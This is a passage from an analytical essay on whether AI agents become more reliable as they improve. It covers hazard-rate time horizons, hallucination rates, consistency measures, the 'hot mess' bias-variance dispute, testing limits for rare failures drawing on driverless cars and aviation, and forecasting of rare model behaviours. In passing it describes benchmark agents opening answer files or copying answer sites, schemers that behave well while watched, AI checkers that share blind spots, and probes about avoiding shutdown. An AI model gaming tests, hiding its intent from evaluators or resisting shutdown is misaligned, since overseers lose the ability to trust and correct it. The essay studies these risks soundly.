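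One way to estimate this is to assume a rule for how success declines with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. An agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, with minutes counted in human working time. Statisticians call that chance the *hazard*. A constant hazard would arise if a long task were a chain of small steps, each with the same independent chance of ending the attempt. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, and its 50% horizon *T*₅₀ is that half-life:

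chance of success on a task of length *t* = 0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀)

An agent that succeeds on half of all one-day tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-day tasks, since it has to get through both days. By the same formula, the horizon for any success rate *p* is ln *p*/ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/693. Engineers call 99% reliability "two nines" and 99.9% "three nines". Under Ord's rule, each nine after the second divides the horizon by about ten.

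Every horizon lengthens tenfold after about 3.3 doublings, which is enough to add another nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, on tasks of the same length. When Ord wrote, the doubling time was seven months, so this took about 23 months. At 3.6 months per doubling, it takes about 12. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would today have a 99% horizon of 35 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of three and a half minutes. A year later, at the faster rate, the 99.9% horizon would be 35 minutes.

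If this is right, premise 1 holds at every level of reliability. Halving the hazard rate doubles all the horizons, so a developer who only wants agents to finish longer tasks also makes them more reliable on short ones.

### Whether the hazard is constant

Ord found that the rule fitted METR's results about as well overall as METR's own curve, using one adjustable number instead of two. But it did not fit the results for human professionals, who succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, or that the figures mixed people of different ability.

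In February 2026 Ord largely withdrew the hypothesis. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the reason is an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This adds a number *k* for the way the hazard changes over the task:

chance of success on a task of length *t* = 0.5^((*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*)

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6 and changing little as models improved. The figure for humans was about 0.37.

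A declining hazard may look like good news, and it is for very long tasks. But it means that more of the failures come early, so short tasks are less safe than the constant-hazard rule implies. With *k* = 0.6, the horizon for a success rate *p* is (ln *p*/ln 0.5)^(1/0.6) times the 50% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the two rules give very different results:

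| | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Time for each further nine | 12 months | 20 months |

It is unclear from the data which curve is right at high success rates. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible, and calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". But the measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is evidence against a constant hazard, which would make the 50% horizon about three times as long as the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long. OpenAI's internal figures of about three hours at 50% and 16 minutes at 80% imply a ratio of more than ten, if they describe the same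 mix of tasks.

There is a further reason to doubt the longer estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a human two minutes turned out to be nearly as hard for an AI as tasks that take 30. An operator who cuts a job from 30 minutes to three would therefore reduce the failure rate tenfold under the constant-hazard rule, but very little on Fithian's estimate. Doublings of the horizon also differ in difficulty, since developers found it much easier to extend it from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours.

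An agent's hazard may not decline as it works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve cannot establish such a decline, because it compares tasks of differing difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent succeeds on 74.5% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would then imply about 41% success on three-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 55%, because most of its successes at that length are on easy tasks. The totals make the hazard appear to fall over time, even though it is constant within each task.

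The same curve is even compatible with a rising hazard. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the possibilities, and Zhao reports that other researchers obtained values of *k* above 1 from METR's repeated runs. Reading those values as a rising hazard also requires assuming that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this assumption on two openly available reasoning models, in four experiments with a made-up task whose steps a program could check. In each experiment, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of material in the prompt.

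This doesn't change the table, which covers success across METR's whole mix of tasks, but it matters to an operator deciding how to use an agent. If the hazard really declined, an agent that got through the first hour would deserve more trust in the second. If instead the tasks differ and longer ones make every step harder, the operator would do better to find out which tasks are hard and split up the long ones.

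### Where newer models made more errors

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that works through problems at length before it answers. Its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, included results from PersonQA, a test of questions about public figures. o3 answered 59% of them correctly, up from 47% for its predecessor o1. It also hallucinated, or stated something false as fact, on 33% of them, up from 16%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

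That explanation seems incomplete. If both rates are shares of all the questions, o1 attempted about 63% of them and o3 about 92%. Of the questions they attempted, o1 got a quarter wrong and o3 more than a third. The extra questions o3 attempted were probably harder, so o3 may not be worse than o1 at the ones o1 could answer. But a user who relied on o3's answers would have received more false ones.

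Zhou and colleagues described a similar pattern in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They compared older and newer models from three families (GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM) on tasks that included addition, anagrams, geography and science. The newer models were right more often, but they tended to give plausible wrong answers to hard questions that the older models had often avoided, for example by changing the subject. The newer models also still made mistakes on easy questions, so there was no range of difficulty in which users could safely stop checking. People who were asked to judge the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct.

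These findings are consistent with falling average error. An answer can be right, wrong or withheld, but accuracy groups wrong and withheld answers together. If a system says "I don't know" less often, its shares of right and wrong answers can both rise. Many tests also score wrong and withheld answers the same, which gives developers little reason to prevent the rise in wrong answers.

Models still hallucinate in 2026, but the measured rate varies widely with the questions, whether the model can search the web, and how the test treats a refusal to answer. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering and had web access, was about 80% less likely than o3 to give a response with a factual error. That November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran models without web access on AA-Omniscience, a difficult knowledge test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest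 accuracy of any model, at 53%, but it answered about 41% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer only about 6%. When it did not answer correctly, it therefore gave a wrong answer rather than declining 88% of the time.

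## Consistency from one attempt to the next

An average success rate, like the one behind METR's 50% time horizon, does not show whether an agent that completes a task once will complete it again. Average error can fall a long way while agents still succeed on some attempts and fail on others at many individual tasks, so evidence that average error is falling is not enough to show that progress also makes systems consistent.

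### Succeeding every time

Suppose an agent succeeds on nine attempts in ten, whatever the task, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If an airline gives it eight refund requests a day, it will mishandle at least one on more than half of days.

Suppose a second agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Its average is also 90%, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of the tasks, compared with 43% for the first agent.

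The metric pass^*k* is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts, and pass@*k* is the share on which it succeeds at least once. With eight attempts, the first agent scores 43% on pass^*k* and almost 100% on pass@*k*, while the second scores 90% on both. If attempts are independent, an agent with an average success rate of *p* has a pass^*k* between *p*^*k* and *p*. It equals *p*^*k* when the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task, and *p* when the agent either always succeeds or always fails at each task.

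Real agents fall somewhere in between. The online article *build for reliability* describes early results from τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents deal with simulated customers. Even the best agents passed all eight runs on less than a quarter of the retail tasks. The τ-bench paper reported that the best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on about 61% of these tasks in a single run. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, it would have passed all eight runs on only about 2% of them. A figure near a quarter would therefore mean that it could do some of the tasks almost every time.

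The measure that matters depends on whether anyone can check the result before it takes effect. A programmer who can test a piece of code may be happy with pass@*k*, because the agent can try again. An agent that sends payments needs a high pass^*k*.

### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents had become more reliable as well as more accurate. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining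 26.

The protocol called for five runs of each task under normal conditions. In further runs, the researchers made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, or reworded the instructions in five ways without changing their meaning. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model then read the record of the run and looked for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the customer's payment. From all this the team calculated twelve measures in four groups:

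| Group | What its measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faulty tools, changed formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination, or whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails; and a score that combines the two |
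| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster.

The measure closest to everyday consistency is the first one, consistency of outcome. For each task it is

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An earlier draft used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, which made agents look less consistent than they were. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the final version corrects it.

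A language model normally chooses each word partly at random. The researchers switched off this randomness in the models that allow it, but repeated runs still differed, partly because the rounding of numbers depends on how busy the servers are. Developers often leave some randomness in to get better answers, so the models that had it switched off may be less consistent in ordinary use than they were in this test.

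### What two years of progress changed

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Calibration and compliance with rules clearly improved, but consistency of outcome did not, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order, and the cost of a run varied widely, especially on GAIA.

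Agents coped well with faulty tools, but several did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, which seems odd for systems so good with language. The effect was larger on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to a completely different web search.

The team publishes its scores on a public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the scores of an early small model and a recent large one show how uneven the progress was:

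| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 71% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.67 | 0.96 |

Most of the gain in overall reliability came from predictability. The consistency group as a whole, which also covers actions and costs, scored 0.72 for both models. Discrimination, where 0.5 is chance level, rose on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA.

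Good calibration is much less useful without good discrimination. Suppose an agent answers ten questions, says it is 70% confident of each answer, and gets seven right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from its confidence which three answers to check.

The tracker's latest update added four models from 2026. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The update also closed several loopholes in the GAIA test. Agents had been able to open a file containing the correct answer, and had often gone straight to a website with a copy of the answers.

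Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and have not yet tried products such as Claude Code. Another scaffold might give quite different results. The safety scores depend on a language model's judgement, which can be unreliable. The choice of measures is also partly subjective, and consistency isn't always desirable, since few people want a brainstorming tool that suggests the same ideas every time.

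### Consistent failure

It may seem strange that Claude 3 Haiku, which failed at most of its tasks, was more consistent than GPT-5.5. The formula explains part of this, because it gives an agent that always fails the same score as one that always succeeds. A user would not see them as equals. The chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed is

accuracy − (1 − consistency)/4

The tracker's pages for individual models, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, Princeton's *GPT-5.2* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5*, give the accuracy and consistency figures for τ-bench. The last column follows from them:

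| Model | Accuracy | Consistency of outcome | Two attempts both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | about 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | about 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | about 75% |

The last column slightly overstates the true chances, because the consistency scores come from only a few runs of each task. Even so, consistency hardly changed while the chance of two successes in a row increased roughly fivefold. The small differences in consistency mean little, because with only 26 tasks, one task with mixed instead of steady results lowers the score by roughly 0.03. The gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is about one task.

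Across the 15 agents on the tracker, consistency of outcome seems to fall and then rise as accuracy increases. The least accurate agent, at 17%, scores 0.80 for consistency. The ten agents with accuracies between 27% and 72% score between 0.55 and 0.73, and the four most accurate, at 74% to 80%, score between 0.81 and 0.87.

This makes sense, because an agent near 0% or 100% accuracy has little room for mixed results. For an average accuracy of *p*, consistency of outcome cannot be lower than (2*p* − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The flat trend of the past two years may partly reflect models passing through the middle of the accuracy range. If so, further progress on the same tasks would make them more consistent, in line with premise 1. Four agents on two benchmarks are too few to be confident of that.

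Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but call this "practically vacuous" because current models are so far from perfect and researchers keep designing harder tests. "Vacuous" seems too strong, since the minimum consistency that accuracy guarantees already matters well short of perfection. Their point about harder tests is more convincing, and it also applies to work. An agent is least consistent on tasks it completes about half the time, and people give better agents harder work, so they may keep seeing the same inconsistency.

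Inconsistency matters less while a person reviews everything the agent does. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular even though they are unreliable, because a programmer approves each change. In their view, an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone.

### Bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of errors will remain as AI improves. An advanced system might fail because it consistently pursues the wrong goal, or because it is a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. Based on research from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they predict more failures of the second kind. That would be a problem for the argument that ordinary capability progress will make AI systems robust, because the remaining failures would look more like accidents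 than like the result of bad motives.

They divide a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer over many attempts. Variance measures how far individual attempts scatter around that average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error.

The calculation is simplest for software tests, which a program either passes or fails. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test in a fraction *p* of its attempts. The error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so variance's share of the error is *p*. If the code passes nine times in ten, the error is 10%, made up of 1 percentage point of bias and 9 of variance, so variance's share is 90%. On a single test, a higher share means only that the model succeeds more often. Over a set of tests, the share also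 depends on whether the failures cluster on particular tests. A system that always fails the same 1% of tests has a variance share of zero, while one that has a 1% chance of failing each test has a share of 99%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would behave, such as whether it would accept changes to its goals. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

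Variance made up a larger share of the error when the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty might have explained the pattern. For each question, the researchers compared the answers that had more reasoning than usual with those that had less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the group with more reasoning.

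The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The share of those errors due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, a trend the researchers describe as noisy. They also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

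Variance's share of error can rise even as models become more reliable. Suppose total error falls from 20% in an older model to 5% in a newer one, while variance's share of it rises from 40% to 80%. The inconsistent part falls from 8% to 4%, and the consistent part from 12% to 1%. The newer model is twice as "incoherent" by this measure, even though it makes half as many inconsistent errors. Premise 1 is about how often systems fail, so a rising share alone is not evidence against it.

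### The dispute over the "hot mess"

LessWrong user RobertM sharply criticised the study in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). He objected that the paper emphasised the results that fitted its story, and argued that larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so in most of its experiments on model size. He accepted that the paper could have honestly reported a finding about longer tasks.

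RobertM's more serious objection was to treating bias as a sign of a wrong goal. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will give the same wrong date every time. That error is pure bias, but it has nothing to do with the model's motives. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly "coherent" by this measure. A powerful system with very little bias and slightly more variance could count as extremely incoherent, and RobertM saw no reason to find that score reassuring about the system's goals.

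Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that parts of the accompanying blog post had been sloppy, and apologised. The authors revised the post to make clear that they had measured the share of error that comes from variance, not how total error changes as models improve. Another author agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because people also use it to mean making few errors or staying consistent within one piece of work. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence" and states that the effect of model size depends on the experiment.

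Sohl-Dickstein otherwise defended the work, pointing out that more intelligent systems were more incoherent in two of the three settings the paper highlights. But those two settings are weak support for a claim about real language models. One is the artificial task with the mathematical surface, and the other is a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. The third setting, in which actual language models answered questions, gave the mixed result. The evidence better supports his more modest conclusion that greater intelligence does not consistently reduce variance's share of the error.

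They also disagreed about deception. RobertM complained that the paper "basically assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers". Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people did not want. RobertM told another commenter that a schemer could look friendly while anyone was measuring it, and on this point he seems to be right. A system that waits for its chance, like the one in Bostrom's story of the treacherous turn, would answer science questions as well as it could. Its errors would be ordinary mistakes, and their balance of bias and variance could not reveal what it was waiting to do.

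A later critic questioned whether the finding about longer reasoning shows that thinking for longer makes a model erratic. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can support almost any of them. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers because of the questions, even if it did not make the model erratic. Splitting the responses to each question by length does not rule this out, because it controls for how hard the question is but not for how many answers a long argument could support.

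One of Hägele and colleagues' results also casts doubt on length as a cause. When they allowed models more reasoning, variance's share of the error fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning were itself the problem, one would expect the share to rise. Models may instead reason longer on attempts where they are already unsure. An operator can still treat an unusually long run as a warning, but cutting it short might not help.

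### What inconsistency means for premise 1

Both studies are compatible with premise 1 if it means that agents fail less often at a given task as they improve. GPT-5.5 is far more likely than Claude 3 Haiku to succeed twice in a row, and the larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors even where those errors became less consistent. Neither study supports the stronger claim that an agent that has shown it can do a task will do it every time.

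Inconsistent failures are easier to correct in one respect, because combining several attempts at the same task can cancel them out. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32 and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. This method works for questions but is much less useful for actions such as deleting a file, which an agent cannot try several times before choosing the most common result.

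Random failures are harder to find than consistent ones. Suppose an operator tests an agent once on each of ten tasks before letting it work alone, and it fails one. If the agent always fails that task and never the others, the operator can solve the problem by giving that task to a person. If the agent instead has a one in ten chance of failing any task, the failed task is no riskier than the others, and giving it to a person won't make the agent fail the other nine any less often.

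## Rare failures that averages do not show

A few hundred tests will expose an agent that fails at random on one task in ten, but any practical number of tests may miss a failure that happens once in a hundred million attempts. Such a failure adds almost nothing to a system's average error, so the good evidence that average error is falling is only weak evidence that the rarest failures are becoming rarer.

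### Why training can leave rare failures in place

Suppose a system makes an ordinary mistake on 1% of its training examples and a disastrous one on one example in a million, and training counts all mistakes equally. Halving the ordinary mistakes lowers the average error 5,000 times as much as eliminating the disastrous ones, so training puts very little pressure on the system to avoid disastrous mistakes. If developers cut the ordinary mistakes a hundredfold, total error falls by about 99%, but the system may make disastrous mistakes as often as before.

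Developers can penalise disastrous mistakes more heavily, but only if the training data contain examples of them. A situation that arises once in a million cases has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100,000 examples. Yudkowsky's point that reality corrects false beliefs also holds only if the AI can try again, and an AI that floods a valley by misjudging a dam may not get another chance.

Rare failures may well decline along with common ones. If both come from the same weakness, such as a poor understanding of what is on the road ahead, fixing it reduces both. A capable system can also reason about something it has never encountered, just as a driver who has never seen a sinkhole will brake for one. But it is hard to confirm that rare failures have declined.

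### How much testing a low failure rate takes

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean trials that a system with a failure rate of *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

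*n* = ln 0.05/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If one trial fails, the totals rise to about 470 and 4,700. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate therefore takes ten times as much testing to confirm, even if developers can achieve it in a year or two.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill people no more often than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so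 the equivalent distance for injuries is only 3.9 million miles.

These are minimum distances, because they assume a perfect record. If the cars did kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers, the company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. The same fleet would take roughly 500 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock point out that safer cars are harder to assess, because they produce fewer failures.

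### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in the RAND report. Waymo compared their crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same five metropolitan areas. It reported 841 fewer crashes with injuries, a reduction of 82%, regardless of who was at fault. Crashes with serious injuries or worse were 95% lower, a difference of 55 crashes according to Waymo's safety page.

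Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026, and about three serious ones instead of 58. Three is a small number for estimating a rate, but the reduction in serious crashes is still at least 85% at the 95% confidence level. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

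This is strong evidence for premise 1, and it extends to fairly rare failures. On this benchmark, human drivers have a serious crash about once every five million miles, and Waymo reduced those crashes by more than it reduced injury crashes in general. If progress fixed only common mistakes, we would expect serious crashes to have fallen by less.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would kill about three people in 270 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just show that Waymo's cars do no worse. Waymo also used many versions of its software over those miles, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo's total was just over 220 million miles in March, according to Quartz (2026), so the fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter.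 At that pace, a single version would need about 16 months without an update or a death to match human drivers on RAND's test.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on the Route 101 freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on city streets.

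Waymo had already paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, made corrections, and gradually resumed them from late July. But the department found "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that the Burlingame incident had caused no injuries or collisions.

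That reply is true, and it is also why crash statistics would not have revealed the problem. A car that enters a closure and hits nobody adds nothing to the crash rate, though the next one might hit a road crew. Waymo has also drawn its human benchmarks from surface streets, according to an earlier version of its safety page, so an 82% reduction in injury crashes is not evidence about freeways. More worrying, the incursions continued after Waymo knew about them and had a strong commercial reason to stop them. But they provided a warning before anyone was hurt, and the regulator acted on it.

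It is also unclear how much of Waymo's success comes from ordinary capability progress, as premise 3 requires. The company introduces its cars through closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads, and remote staff can help when a car has a problem. The 82% reflects these precautions as well as the driving system. It is also a rate, so it does not show the total number of crashes. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, even though crashes per mile fell.

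### One failure in a billion hours

The target in aviation is far stricter than in road traffic. The usual standard for a critical aircraft system is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/*p* rule, testers would need three billion flight hours without such a failure to confirm it, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined engineers' proposals for getting around this. They used a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this target would run for ten billion hours between failures on average. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

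One proposal was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.08% after the sixth. This is a small example of premise 1, since the failure rate fell about fourfold with each repair. However, each bug also took about four times as long to find as the one before. On this trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

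Another proposal was redundancy. Suppose three teams write three versions of a program, each version fails on one run in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the versions run once a second and fail independently, the system fails about once in 90 million hours. If they don't fail independently, the chance of failure could be as high as about 1% in a single hour. When the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. People working from the same specification tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

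AI developers face the same uncertainty when they use one AI system to check another. The "shield" in Google DeepMind's plan checks each action before it takes effect, but it greatly improves reliability only if it does not share the main system's blind spots. If the shield and the main system each fail once in 10,000 cases, they would fail together once in a hundred million cases if their failures are independent, but once in 10,000 if they always fail in the same cases. Developers would have to test the pair together to find out how often both fail, which brings back the original problem.

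Butler and Finelli did find that testing is feasible for one kind of system, which makes few decisions and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the aviation target would take about 1.3 years instead of more than a million. Such testing might help with an AI that occasionally makes a very important decision, provided that the simulated decisions resemble the real ones and someone can judge whether each answer was right.

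Their conclusion is about what testing can establish, and it doesn't imply that the software is unsafe. Airliners carry far more software now than in 1993 and are safer. Engineers achieved this partly by reasoning about designs they could inspect, which is much harder with a large neural network. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability one can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". Premise 1 could therefore be true of the rarest failures in AI systems without anyone being able to show it by testing.

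### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

The 3/*p* rule uses very little of the available information because it counts each trial only as a pass or a failure. With a language model, one can also measure how close it came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such measurements to estimate how a model would behave over many more queries than were tested.

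For each query, they estimated the probability that the model would respond with a given unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They could often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to words. Otherwise they sampled many answers to the same query and counted how many showed the behaviour. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries in the test set to a larger set. The method assumes that if *p* is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query, −ln *p* falls as a power of the number of queries.

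Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has about a one in nine million (e^(−16)) chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has about a one in 3,000 (e^(−8)) chance. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 should have about a 2% (e^(−4)) chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 14% (e^(−2)) chance. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure. The chance of at least one failure in 100,000 user queries would be about even, counting the smaller risks of all the other queries.

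Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on whether Claude models would reveal how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. A model's typical behaviour was a poor guide to its worst. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries instead of concentrating on the riskiest, underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

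They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about, for example, whether to avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not, they were off by 14 points. Their advantage over the simpler method, which was off by 18 points, was smaller in those cases. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

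A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can still warn that a failure will probably appear after release, but it is much too inaccurate to certify that the failure won't appear. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Companies' models answer billions of queries a day, so a forecast from 1,000 test queries would have to cover a million times as many queries as were tested. Jones and colleagues think their method would extend to such numbers, but Butler and Finelli's warning that a pattern at moderate failure rates may not hold at extremely low ones applies here too.

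The method also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers did, so it does not cover opponents who adapt their queries to the model or people who find new uses for it. Testers must also know which behaviour to measure. For example, a forecast of how often a car will brake too late would not have shown that it might drive into an area closed for construction.

### Catastrophes in Christiano's account of alignment

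Christiano's definition of alignment excludes competence, but he did not rely on ordinary progress to prevent all rare failures. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), he defined a catastrophe as an event too terrible for people to accept even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He noted that ordinary machine learning typically cannot reliably avoid such events without strong statistical assumptions.

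He proposes letting the system learn from catastrophes that have not happened. During training, a judge can examine any record of what the system observed and did, whether real or invented. The judge marks a record as catastrophic if the observations were plausible and the system's decision was catastrophically bad. Trainers then add these records to the training data with a penalty. The judge is not available once the system is in use, so the system must learn to avoid such decisions before then.

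If trainers could search every possible situation, this process would provably remove the catastrophic decisions, as long as some way of acting is always safe. But the number of situations grows exponentially, so Christiano suggested training a second AI to look for the failures. For systems more capable than those of the time, the judge would also need AI help, since a human might not recognise a catastrophic action.

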